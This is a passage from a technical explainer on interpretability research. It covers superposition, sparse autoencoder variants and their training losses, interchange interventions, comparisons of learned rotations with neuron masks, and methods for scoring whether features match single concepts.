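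For three equally important and equally rare concepts in two dimensions, the best arrangement is the equilateral triangle from the example. Elhage and colleagues also define how much of a dimension each concept gets. If all directions have length 1, a concept's share is 1 divided by the sum of the squared dot products of its direction with every direction, including itself. In the triangle, each concept gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 of a dimension, so the three together use both dimensions.

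Whether two concepts share a dimension depends on whether they occur together. The toy networks tended to put concepts that occur together at right angles, where they do not interfere, and concepts that never occur together in opposite directions. When there was no room for two concepts that always occur together, the network merged them into one direction representing their sum. The activation vector then no longer contains their difference, so no featurizer can recover it.

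Elhage and colleagues describe some of this geometry as seemingly "too elegant to be true" and suspect that it is partly a quirk of the toy model. The toy networks are also easier to study than language models because the experimenters chose the concepts and could look up each one's direction in W. In a language model, nobody knows the directions or how many there are.

### Learning the directions

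A sparse autoencoder tries to learn the directions from activation vectors alone. It has two layers, an encoder that turns an activation vector h into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder that turns f back into an approximation ĥ of the original:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of W_enc detects one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The set of these directions is called a dictionary. Training minimises

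loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …),

averaged over a large number of activation vectors. The language model itself stays frozen. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which charges for the total strength of all features, and the constant λ sets the price.

A dictionary can have many times more features than the activation vectors have dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer with 512 MLP neurons and tried sizes from 512 to 131,072 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

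The squared error and the L1 penalty work against each other. The squared error alone is lowest when the features rebuild the vector exactly, however many features that takes, and a large dictionary usually has many ways to do this. In the triangle, d1 + d2 + d3 = 0, so adding the same amount to all three strengths does not change the reconstruction. The codes (0, 1, 0), (0.3, 1.3, 0.3) and (5, 6, 5) all decode to d2. Their total strengths are 1, 1.9 and 16, so the L1 penalty selects the first. If λ is too high, the loss is lowest when every feature is off and nothing is rebuilt.

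*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) tested whether the penalty matters by training one dictionary with λ set to zero. With the sparse dictionaries, changing a model's behaviour by a given amount took edits to fewer features than with PCA. The dictionary trained without the penalty did not have this advantage, so a large set of directions is not enough by itself.

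An SAE also avoids two restrictions of a learned rotation. Its directions do not have to be perpendicular, and the direction it uses to detect a feature can differ from the one it uses to write the feature back. For two concepts A and B whose directions are 60 degrees apart, the encoder can detect A along a direction perpendicular to B, so that B does not affect the result, while the decoder writes along A's own direction. Cunningham and colleagues used the same matrix for encoding and decoding, partly because they expected the two directions to be nearly the same. Most later SAEs learn two separate matrices.

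In large dictionaries, many features die during training. A feature whose reading is negative on every input outputs zero, and small changes to its weights don't change that, so gradient descent cannot revive it. In Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs, 2, 35 and 65 per cent of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left the dictionary of 34 million features with only about 12 million working ones. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features to match vectors that the SAE was rebuilding badly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, added a loss term that makes dead features predict the remaining error, and started the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder. With both changes, only 7 per cent of the features were dead in an SAE with 16 million features, compared with up to 90 per cent in tests with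 no countermeasures.

### Shrinkage, and how newer SAEs avoid it

Researchers want to keep the number of active features (called L0) low, but that count, like IIA, provides no useful gradient for training. They use the L1 penalty instead, which steadily pushes feature activations towards zero.

The L1 penalty also lowers the readings of features that should be active, which is called shrinkage. Say a vector contains one concept with strength s along a direction of length 1, and the feature for that concept has a reading of f. The loss is then (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a concept with strength 1 gets a reading of 0.9, and a concept weaker than 0.1 gets a reading of 0. Templeton and colleagues, who used an L1 penalty, believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs however many features they trained.

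Halving a feature's strength and doubling the length of its direction halves its penalty without changing the reconstruction or reducing the number of active features. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues fix all directions at length 1, while Templeton and colleagues multiply each strength by the length of its direction before adding up the penalty.

The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues has no sparsity penalty. Its encoder computes a reading for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss contains only the squared error, so no penalty pushes the remaining readings towards zero, and the experimenter chooses the number of active features directly. Barez and colleagues report that values of k between 32 and 150 are common. A plain TopK SAE uses the same k for every token. Batch TopK instead sets a total for a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features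 than others.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate threshold for each feature. Readings below the threshold become zero, and readings above it pass through unchanged. Suppose a feature reads 0.9 when its concept is present and 0.1 when interference causes a false alarm. A ReLU keeps both readings. Lowering the bias by 0.2 removes the false alarm but also cuts the true reading to 0.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.2 removes the false alarm and leaves the true reading at 0.9.

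JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of active features directly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around the missing gradient by estimating how the *average* loss would change if the threshold moved slightly, using the readings close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, their SAEs rebuilt activation vectors at least as accurately as TopK SAEs with the same number of active features. Human and automated raters found randomly chosen features from both kinds about equally interpretable. Barez and colleagues caution that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably make an SAE more useful for other tasks.

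Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, address a different problem, in which specific features take over parts of general ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training several nested dictionaries at once. With sizes of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, for example, the first 1,000 features must be able to rebuild the vector alone, and so must the first 4,000 and the full set. The early features therefore have to stay general, while the later ones can add detail. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), two training runs may still find different features.

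### Why expect the features to be concepts?

SAEs are trained without labels, and none of these losses measures whether a person could describe what a feature responds to. Templeton and colleagues write that their objective "is only a proxy for what we really are interested in", namely interpretability, and that they do not know how to tell whether they have balanced its two terms well.

Sparsity and reconstruction accuracy are only a proxy for useful features, and improving them can even make the features useless. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a direction for every possible vector, and so reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active feature. Such an SAE would be as sparse and accurate as possible but would reveal no structure in the activations.

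The loss also has no term for a feature's effect on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues present this as an advantage, because researchers can then use these effects as an independent test of the features. That seems right, but it also means that an SAE can leave out a direction the model's answer depends on. The squared error weights a direction by how much the activation vectors vary along it, so leaving out one with little variance barely increases the loss, and the earlier results on PCA show that a network can rely heavily on such directions.

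The superposition hypothesis gives a reason to expect concepts anyway. If it holds, and only a few concepts are active on any one input, every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list. Bricken and colleagues therefore "seek a decomposition which is sparse and overcomplete", where overcomplete means that it has more directions than the space has dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues also hoped to "resolve superposition in language models using a scalable, unsupervised method".

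Before using SAEs, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried to train networks without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time. The neurons remained polysemantic because the cross-entropy loss used to train language models can favour ambiguous neurons, as in the earlier example of the single on-off neuron. SAEs are trained on squared error instead, so Bricken and colleagues expected them to avoid this problem.

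Barez and colleagues trace SAEs back to signal processing methods and to similar work in the 1990s by the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field. Olshausen and Field looked for a set of basic patterns that could rebuild any small patch of a natural photograph when a few of them were added together. The patterns they found resembled those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Templeton and colleagues note that neurons have since switched roles. In the original work, neurons were the sparse causes that explained the images, whereas for an SAE the neurons' activations are the data and the features are the causes.

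Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long sparse list from a short vector. Solving this problem exactly is computationally intractable (NP-hard), but some methods approximate the solution better than an SAE does. For the vector (0.50, 0.87) in the triangle, a method that searches through possible codes would find the correct code, (1, 1, 0), while the SAE's encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0).

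Bricken and colleagues tried several such methods but preferred the SAE because it can handle billions of vectors and because a stronger method might recover concepts that the network itself cannot read. Like an SAE's encoder, an MLP block starts with a matrix and a nonlinearity, so it has much the same limits. If neither can detect that both concepts are at full strength, then (0.5, 0.5, 0) may be a fair description of the information available to the next layer. This argument is sensible for a single layer, though later layers could in principle combine several steps and separate the concepts better.

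It's less clear that the true directions can be recovered in a real model, even if they exist. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments and theory in which sparse reconstruction finds the directions that generated the data. Barez and colleagues add that the classical guarantees of recovery require the directions to be close to perpendicular. When many directions are close together, different sparse combinations can produce the same vector, and Barez and colleagues think this is probably unavoidable in large language models. They therefore recommend treating an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition among several. Researchers have to test experimentally whether those features are closer to single concepts than neurons are.

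### Changing a feature and putting the vector back

Intervening on SAE features follows the same steps as intervening on rotated coordinates, but decoding does not return the original vector even when no feature has been changed. Feeding the reconstruction to the model would therefore mix the effect of the intervention with the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error.

The usual solution is to save the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, and add it back after decoding. Cunningham and colleagues write an interchange intervention in a form that does this automatically:

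h_new = h_base + Σ (f_i,cf − f_i,base) d_i,

where the sum runs over the chosen features, d_i is the direction of feature i, and "cf" again marks the counterfactual input. Only differences between feature strengths enter the formula, so the error on the base input stays where it was. If no feature changes, the model runs exactly as before.

In the triangle example, suppose the base contains only concept 3, the counterfactual contains only concept 2, and we want to add concept 2 to the base. The SAE codes for the base and counterfactual are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Copying feature 2 from the counterfactual into the base adds exactly d2 to the base vector, which gives the vector the network would have had with both concepts active. A rotation with an axis along d2 would add too much. Interference from concept 3 gives the base a coordinate of −0.5 on that axis, so raising it to the counterfactual's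 value of 1 adds 1.5 times d2. The SAE avoids this error because its ReLU has already set the negative value to 0.

Researchers can also set a feature to a value they choose. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that responds to Arabic script and set it to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also fixed it at its highest observed value to see how that changed the model's continuation of a list of numbers. Templeton and colleagues call such changes feature steering. When they fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at 10 times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet started describing itself as the bridge.

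Steering at such values shows that a direction can influence the output, but it is weaker evidence about the model's normal operation than an interchange intervention, which uses only values that occur on real inputs. Templeton and colleagues usually had to go beyond the observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed one feature while related features that would normally be active with it stayed off. At around 100 times the maximum observed value, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token over and over.

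### What stays behind in the error

Adding the error back protects the model from damage, but the experimenter then cannot intervene on anything the SAE failed to capture. In the triangle example, if only concept 3 is active in the base and concepts 1 and 2 are both active in the counterfactual, the counterfactual's code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which decodes to half of the true vector. The other half, (0.25, 0.43), is reconstruction error, so copying feature 2 brings in concept 2 at only half strength. If the SAE had no feature for concept 2 at all, no choice of features to copy would bring it in.

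Even overwriting every SAE feature does not fully replace the base vector with the counterfactual vector, as it would with a rotation. The result is the counterfactual's reconstruction plus the base's error, and the counterfactual's own error is left out.

Cunningham and colleagues encountered this limit with sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the model should continue with "Bob". They replaced "Bob" with "Vanessa" in the counterfactual and copied over more and more of its features, measuring how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence. Dictionaries trained with a stronger sparsity penalty had larger reconstruction errors, and their closest match was worse.

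Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activation vectors, which leaves up to 35 per cent in the error. This figure is hard to interpret because variance is a poor guide to importance. Gao and colleagues instead measured how leaving out the error affects a model's behaviour. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and replaced activation vectors with their reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

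The same SAE scores 98.2 per cent on a more common scale, where 100 per cent means no damage and 0 per cent is the damage from replacing the activation vectors with zeros. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well, so the comparison in computing power gives a better idea of how much is missing.

Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the error fell predictably as they added features, and that their formula fitted much better when it included a remainder that no number of features would remove. They suggest this remainder may be noise or some other kind of structure. Concepts that lie on a curve, like the months in Llama-3.1-8B, could be an example of such structure, since a few fixed directions can only approximate a circle. Some of the error also comes from concepts the dictionary has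 not learned. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that even 34 million features were orders of magnitude too few for Claude 3 Sonnet.

An interchange intervention on SAE features can therefore fail even when the activation vector contains the concept. One way to check is to swap the entire vector as well. If that has the predicted effect but swapping every SAE feature does not, the reconstruction error contained at least part of the information the model used.

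## Why were featurizers expected to beat choosing a set of neurons?

In their 2024 benchmark, Huang and colleagues wrote that featurizers "should have a significant advantage" over methods that identify a concept with a set of neurons, and noted that nobody had yet benchmarked featurizers. The intuition is that a set of polysemantic neurons large enough to carry one concept will also carry parts of others, while a featurizer can give the concept its own coordinates.

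The argument is weak where it assumes that the featurizer has found such coordinates. This assumption is much better supported for learned rotations than for SAEs. Neurons may also do better than the intuition suggests, which would make the expected advantage smaller.

### Choosing neurons with a learned mask

The simplest way to look for important neurons is to set them to zero one at a time and see how the output changes. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, point out that this can only detect neurons that matter individually, and that setting a neuron to zero does not necessarily turn off its function. Testing every combination is impractical, because 1,300 neurons form about 31 trillion sets of five.

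They instead used gradient descent to learn which neurons to change and what values to give them. Their model was an LSTM (a type of recurrent network common in language modelling before transformers) with 1,300 hidden neurons. They wanted it to prefer a plural verb where it had preferred a singular one, or the reverse. Changing five neurons at the subject of the sentence was enough in 89 per cent of cases. A separate term in the loss kept the model's other predictions close to the originals.

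DBM applies the same idea to interchange interventions. It learns one number m_i for each neuron and builds the new activation vector as

h_new = (1 − w) ∘ h_base + w ∘ h_cf, where w_i = sigmoid(m_i/T).

This is the Boundless DAS formula without the rotation and with a separate weight for each neuron. A weight of 0 keeps the base value, a weight of 1 copies the counterfactual value, and values in between are used only during training. The loss is the same cross-entropy that DAS uses.

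The temperature T falls during training, from 1 to 0.01 in Mueller and colleagues' experiments. At these temperatures, a neuron with m_i = 0.2 has a weight of 0.55 at the start and practically 1 at the end. Lowering T makes the masks "snap to 0 or 1" (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024, *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*). Huang and colleagues also add a penalty that favours small sets, but Mueller and colleagues do not, so their masks can include any number of neurons.

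The initials also stand for "differential binary masking", and Mueller and colleagues use both names. "Desiderata" comes from *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023). In that paper, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues learned a mask over the 1,640 attention heads and MLP blocks of LLaMA-13B to find the components that fetch the value of a variable x when the model does arithmetic with x and y. A desideratum is a requirement on what a swap should do. For example, swapping in components from a prompt with a different x should produce that prompt's answer, and swapping in components from a prompt with a different operation, such as minus in place of plus, should change nothing.

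With only the requirement about x, the mask selected ten late MLP blocks. Swapping them gave the intended answer 93 per cent of the time, but when only the operation differed, the model kept its original answer 11 per cent of the time. Davies and colleagues suggest that these blocks write the finished result. With both requirements, the mask selected nine attention heads and one MLP block, mostly in the middle of the model, and the two scores were 84 and 82 per cent. Masks and DAS both find whatever satisfies the loss, so a loss that tests only for the intended change can select the wrong part of the model.

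### What a learned rotation guarantees

At a given size, the best learned rotation cannot do worse than the best set of neurons on the training objective. To see why, write the swap of k neurons in the same form as DAS:

neurons: h_new = h_base + E Eᵀ (h_cf − h_base)

DAS: h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_cf − h_base)

Each of the k columns of E is the axis of one chosen neuron, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The columns of R can be any k perpendicular unit vectors. E meets that condition, so every set of k neurons is also a possible solution for DAS. The lowest loss over all R is therefore no higher than the lowest loss over all E.

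DAS can choose from far more subspaces than a method that selects neurons. With 4,096 neurons and k = 8, there are about 2 × 10²⁴ possible sets of neurons. Each set corresponds to one point in the continuous, 32,704-dimensional space of 8-dimensional subspaces that DAS searches.

The argument only works because DAS learns its rotation from the same objective. PCA also rotates the activation vector, but it chooses its axes by variance. Choosing k principal components therefore means choosing from a different finite list of subspaces, which may be better or worse than those given by sets of neurons.

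The argument also doesn't establish how large the advantage is. If a concept lies exactly along a few neuron axes, the best rotation does no better than selecting those neurons. A slightly better fit on the training pairs is weak evidence that the concept is spread over many neurons, because a larger family of solutions will usually fit a little better anyway.

The guarantee has several further gaps:

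- **Loss and accuracy can disagree.** Suppose there are two possible answers and two test pairs. One solution gives the predicted answer a probability of 0.55 on both pairs, for an average loss of 0.60 and an IIA of 100 per cent. Another gives it 0.99 on one pair and 0.45 on the other. The average loss is lower, at 0.40, but the IIA is only 50 per cent.
- **Gradient descent may miss the best rotation.** In Geiger and colleagues' network for hierarchical equality, the brute-force search over neurons reached an IIA of 0.57 for the left equality in the third hidden layer, while no DAS run got above 0.50. Both scores are near chance, so this matters little for their conclusions, but a perfect optimiser would probably not have fallen behind.
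- **A good fit may not carry over to new inputs.** An eight-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional vector takes 32,768 numbers to write down, compared with 4,096 for a mask. Huang and colleagues test on cities that were absent from training, and there the directions that multi-task DAS had learned in early layers of Llama2-7B failed.
- **The sizes may differ.** Mueller and colleagues fix k for DAS but let the mask choose how many neurons to swap.

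DAS can score lower than a neuron mask when the mask is free to select more dimensions. One of Mueller and colleagues' tasks uses multiple-choice science questions, and one of its causal variables is the letter of the answer. At the last token of the last layer, the model is about to output that letter, so swapping the whole activation vector is certain to transfer it. A mask can come close by selecting nearly every neuron, but DAS had only half of the dimensions. In Gemma-2 2B, the best-layer scores were 100 per cent for the whole vector, 99 for the mask and 94 for DAS. Chaudhary and Geiger avoid this mismatch in size by learning a rotation and a mask over its coordinates together, which makes a neuron mask of any size a special case of their DAS.

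The guarantee also covers only neurons from the activation vector that DAS rotates, so it does not apply to a set of neurons drawn from several layers. Such sets can work better than sets from a single layer. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) made three language models perform tasks such as naming a country's capital, without any examples in the prompt, by adding learned amounts to individual neurons, here the entries of attention-head outputs. Changing between 1 and 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the total, was typically enough. This worked better than adding a function vector, which is a dense vector derived from examples of the task, and often as well as putting ten examples in the prompt. When they allowed only a few neurons, sets spread across layers clearly beat sets from a single layer. However, they tuned the amounts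 for each task and did not compare neurons with a learned rotation, so the result does not show that neurons are better coordinates.

### Why sparse autoencoders have no such guarantee

An SAE learns its features before anyone chooses a concept to look for. A mask can then select among those features, but they may not include the original neurons or any features that isolate the concept at least as well.

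An SAE can even do worse than neurons that each already stand for one concept. Suppose neuron 1 is 1 when concept A is present and 0 otherwise, neuron 2 does the same for B, and all four combinations are equally common. Compare an SAE that copies the two neurons with one that adds a third feature along the diagonal between them:

| Concepts present | Neurons | Two features | Three features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
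| neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| both | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 1.41) |

Both SAEs can rebuild every vector exactly. The average total feature strength is 1 with two features and 0.85 with three, so the L1 penalty is lower for the SAE with three features.

If a base input has both concepts and a counterfactual has neither, removing A while keeping B should give (0, 1). Swapping neuron 1 does this. With the three-feature SAE, only the diagonal feature, "A and B together", differs between the two inputs. Swapping it gives (0, 0) and leaving it alone gives (1, 1), so no selection of features works. The diagonal feature is reasonable for describing the data but bad for changing A alone.

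SAEs were therefore expected to beat neurons because of what Chaudhary and Geiger call a "hope" that the new features will match concepts people can understand. They note that an SAE could in principle match DAS if it had features spanning the same subspaces. An SAE also provides more candidates for the mask. For example, Huang and colleagues trained one with 16,384 features on vectors with 4,096 entries.

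There was also reason to doubt SAEs before anyone ran the comparison. Huang and colleagues cite 2018 work that found that representations with a separate coordinate for each underlying factor are hard to learn without supervision. A mask adds supervision only after the SAE is trained, so it can select among the SAE's features but cannot change them.

### Are neurons better than arbitrary directions?

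The idea that neurons are the wrong units of analysis is much older than either method. Geiger and colleagues trace it to 1986, when the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described distributed representations as patterns, meaning linear combinations of the neuron axes. He proposed that viewing a network in a basis not aligned with its neurons could reveal interpretable structure. DAS comes close to implementing this proposal directly, using gradient descent to find the basis.

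In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared individual neurons in the high layers of neural networks with random linear combinations of those neurons. They found "no distinction" between the two using several methods of analysis, which suggested to them that meaning is in the activation space as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

The finding that random directions look as meaningful as neurons gives no reason to prefer neurons, but it is weaker support for featurizers than it may seem. The methods of analysis may count too many directions as meaningful to distinguish good ones from bad ones. The finding also does not show that better directions exist.

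*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested the same question with a stricter measure and got the opposite result. Network Dissection scores a neuron in a vision network by how well the image regions where it is active overlap with regions people have labelled with a concept, such as "dog". Rotating the axes at random should lower these scores if training aligns concepts with individual neurons, but leave them about the same if interpretability is a property of typical directions. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, random rotations lowered the scores significantly, and for most concepts the best single neuron matched better than the best rotated direction.

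So the neurons in AlexNet are not arbitrary, and treating them as if they were underestimates neuron sets. A follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), reports many interpretable neurons in later vision models too. The experiment shows that neurons beat typical directions, but a random rotation is a poor stand-in for a learned one because DAS searches for the best direction, and its options include the neuron axes.

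By 2022, interpretability researchers commonly preferred directions over individual neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives polysemantic neurons as one of the main reasons, along with the success of dimensionality reduction in finding directions that encode single features. It also notes that scaling up a layer's activations in a nonlinear network can switch neurons in later layers on or off, so the same direction may have different effects at different strengths. This problem applies equally to individual neurons, since each neuron is also a direction.

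### Where neurons should do worst

AlexNet applies a ReLU to each neuron separately. This gives it a privileged basis, because ReLU has a different effect in a rotated basis. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). When a concept has its own neuron, the network can use ReLU to filter out weak false readings of it, but when the concept is spread across two neurons, ReLU cuts off parts of a mixture instead.

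The residual stream has no privileged basis by design, since the matrices that write to it and read from it can absorb any rotation. The normalisation step before each block mostly preserves this property. Dividing a vector by its length gives the same result in every rotated basis, and the next matrix can absorb the scaling of individual entries that usually follows. The axes could still be meaningful, because common training algorithms such as Adam adjust each weight separately and so do not treat all rotations alike.

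| Where the neurons are | What treats each entry separately | Reason to expect meaningful neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream | almost nothing | none from the architecture |
| Attention-head output | nothing | none from the architecture |
| MLP block, after the nonlinearity | the nonlinearity | yes |
| Hidden state of an LSTM | gates and a nonlinearity | yes |

The case for featurizers should therefore be strongest in the residual stream, where most comparisons with DAS take place, and weaker for MLP neurons. De Cao and colleagues' five LSTM neurons fit this pattern. The hierarchical equality network is an exception, since DAS did far better there than choosing a set of neurons, despite the ReLU.

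A set of neurons can work surprisingly well even in an arbitrary basis. Suppose a residual stream with thousands of entries represents two concepts, A and B, each as a direction of length 1 whose entries resemble independent draws from a normal distribution. Swapping a set of neurons transfers a share of A equal to the sum of A's squared entries over that set. The 30 per cent of neurons with the largest entries for A, positive or negative, carry 78 per cent of A but only about 30 per cent of B. If the model's answer depends on whether the old or the new value is stronger, swapping these neurons changes its answer about A but not its answer about B, even though no single neuron stands for A.

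Similar selection may help explain the results of Ernst and colleagues, since attention-head outputs also have no privileged basis. Their method had tens of thousands of entries to choose from and tuned a separate amount for each, so it could combine entries that mean little individually.

Selecting neurons helps less when a concept occupies many dimensions. Different countries may lie along different directions, and a neuron with a large entry in one country's direction will often have an ordinary entry in the others. In the extreme case, swapping a given share of the neurons transfers about that share of every concept. Chaudhary and Geiger's neuron masks in an early layer of GPT-2 look much like this. The mask meant to change a city's country but not its continent swapped 89 per cent of the neurons. The country nearly always changed, but the model got the continent wrong in 54 per cent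 of tests. The mask meant to change the continent but not the country swapped only 12 per cent, which kept the country intact but changed the continent less than half of the time.

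## Is a sparse autoencoder feature closer to a single concept than a neuron is?

The SAE loss does not measure whether features match concepts, so researchers check this separately, usually by looking at the text on which a feature fires. These checks show what a feature responds to, but not whether the model uses it.

The answer depends on what counts as one concept. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme. It also fires on division by zero and invalid function arguments, but not on typos in English prose. The feature is monosemantic if "errors in code" is a single concept, and polysemantic if typos and division by zero are separate concepts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of examples. On this definition,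 the inputs that activate a feature always form a concept, though people may have no word for it, so whether a feature counts as polysemantic depends on human vocabulary.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no single ReLU feature can isolate certain concepts. A ReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Suppose a model represents temperature as position along a line from cold to hot. Any feature that fires on "warm" must also fire on "hot" or "cold". A ReLU neuron that reads the same vector has the same limitation.

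### How to score a feature

The simplest method is to have people read examples of text that activate a feature or neuron and judge what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues did this for random samples of 50 features and 50 neurons, and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. But nobody can read examples for millions of features, so most studies use language models as raters.

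Cunningham and colleagues used a method that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023:

1. Run the model on 50,000 fragments of text, each 64 tokens long. Record the feature's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations, show five of them to GPT-4, and ask it to describe when the feature fires.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activation on every token of ten other fragments, five highly activating and five random.
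4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the feature's score.

In a simpler variant, detection scoring, the second model predicts only whether the feature fires somewhere in a passage. If half of the passages activate the feature, guessing scores 0.5.

Templeton and colleagues also used a specificity rubric. Claude 3 Opus compared a feature's description with about 1,000 pieces of text on which the feature fired. It gave a score of 0 if the description was irrelevant to the text, and 3 if the description cleanly identified the part that activated the feature.

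All of these methods can favour a feature's strongest activations. Say a feature fires at strength 10 on 100 tokens about bridges and at strength 1 on 900 unrelated tokens. The top 20 examples will all be about bridges, so a rater will call it a bridge feature, although 90 per cent of its firings are about something else. Plotting the rubric's ratings against activation strength can reveal this. Templeton and colleagues did so for four features they had picked for their clear interpretations, and all four became less specific as they fired more weakly. For example, a transport infrastructure feature fired weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

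Very weak activations can add up across tokens. In the bridge example, they make up 900 of the 1,900 units of total activation. The argument that they matter little because the strongest activations affect the model most applies to any single token, but not necessarily to their combined effect.

Cunningham and colleagues checked for the bias by scoring features on random fragments only. The scores fell considerably, but SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers. Scoring on random fragments has the opposite problem, because ten fragments contain only 640 tokens and often include no strong activation of a rare feature.

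The rubric also doesn't measure how often a feature fails to fire on its concept, because it is applied only to text where the feature did fire. A feature that fires on one in ten mentions of bridges and nothing else would get a perfect rating. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring such misses because an unbiased sample of text about a concept is hard to produce. As a basic check, they gave the model the opening sentence of the Golden Gate Bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features in every language they tried.

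Detection scoring can catch a description that is too broad only if the test includes passages that fit the description but do not activate the feature. For example, if a feature fires only on text about cardiology but its description says "medical text", random passages will rarely expose the mistake, because few of them are about other areas of medicine.

Low scores can be misleading too. The describing model may fail to find the pattern, particularly if it involves the previous or next token. Some features are also easier to describe by their effect on the output, which the describing model is not given.

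### The comparisons with neurons

Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE features from the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small six-layer language model, with individual coordinates, random directions, principal components and directions found by independent component analysis (ICA). They scored 150 features from each method. ICA looks for directions along which the data are as far from a normal distribution as possible. This is a sensible way to look for rare concepts because values along a direction that mixes many small contributions tend to be normally distributed, while values along a direction for one rare concept are near zero most of the time and occasionally large.

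SAE features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and in the final layer the SAE was barely better than the other methods. Individual coordinates of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions, as expected, so beating them is weak evidence that SAE features are more interpretable than MLP neurons. When Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on MLP neurons, many features were more interpretable than the neurons, but in some dictionaries fewer than half of the features fired often enough to be scored.

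Small SAEs, with fewer features than the activation vector has dimensions, scored about as well as larger ones, though they reconstructed the vectors less accurately. The gain in interpretability therefore can't come only from having room for more concepts than there are neurons.

Bricken and colleagues compared features with MLP neurons in a one-layer model and also found the features more interpretable. Some features corresponded to clearly defined sets of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. For these features, they could calculate how much more likely such tokens were when the feature was active, without relying on a rater's description.

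Templeton and colleagues repeated the comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random features and 100 random MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote the descriptions and predicted the activations. The features were significantly more interpretable on average and scored higher on the specificity rubric.

An SAE would be of little use if its features just copied neurons from earlier layers. To check this, Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of the features in their smallest SAE with every neuron in all preceding layers. For 82 per cent of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so it accounted for at most 9 per cent of the variance in the feature's activation. The best-matching neurons were also almost unrelated in meaning to the features. This test shows that the features differ from neurons, but it is the ratings that suggest they are better.

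Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, avoided written descriptions altogether. They used labelled datasets, such as news articles sorted by topic, and measured how differently each unit (a feature or a neuron) behaves across the labels. With k labels, a unit's separability is

√[(H(mixture) − average H(single label)) / log₂ k].

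H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. "Single label" means the distribution of the unit's activation on inputs with one label, and "mixture" is the average of these distributions. Separability is 0 if the unit behaves identically for all labels and 1 if its activations for different labels never overlap. For example, if two labels are equally common, a unit that is either on or off and fires on 70 per cent of inputs with one label and 30 per cent with the other has a separability of 0.34. With 80 and 20 per cent, it is 0.53.

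These are the averages for Gemma-2-2B, with two SAEs of different sizes:

| Labels | Neurons | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
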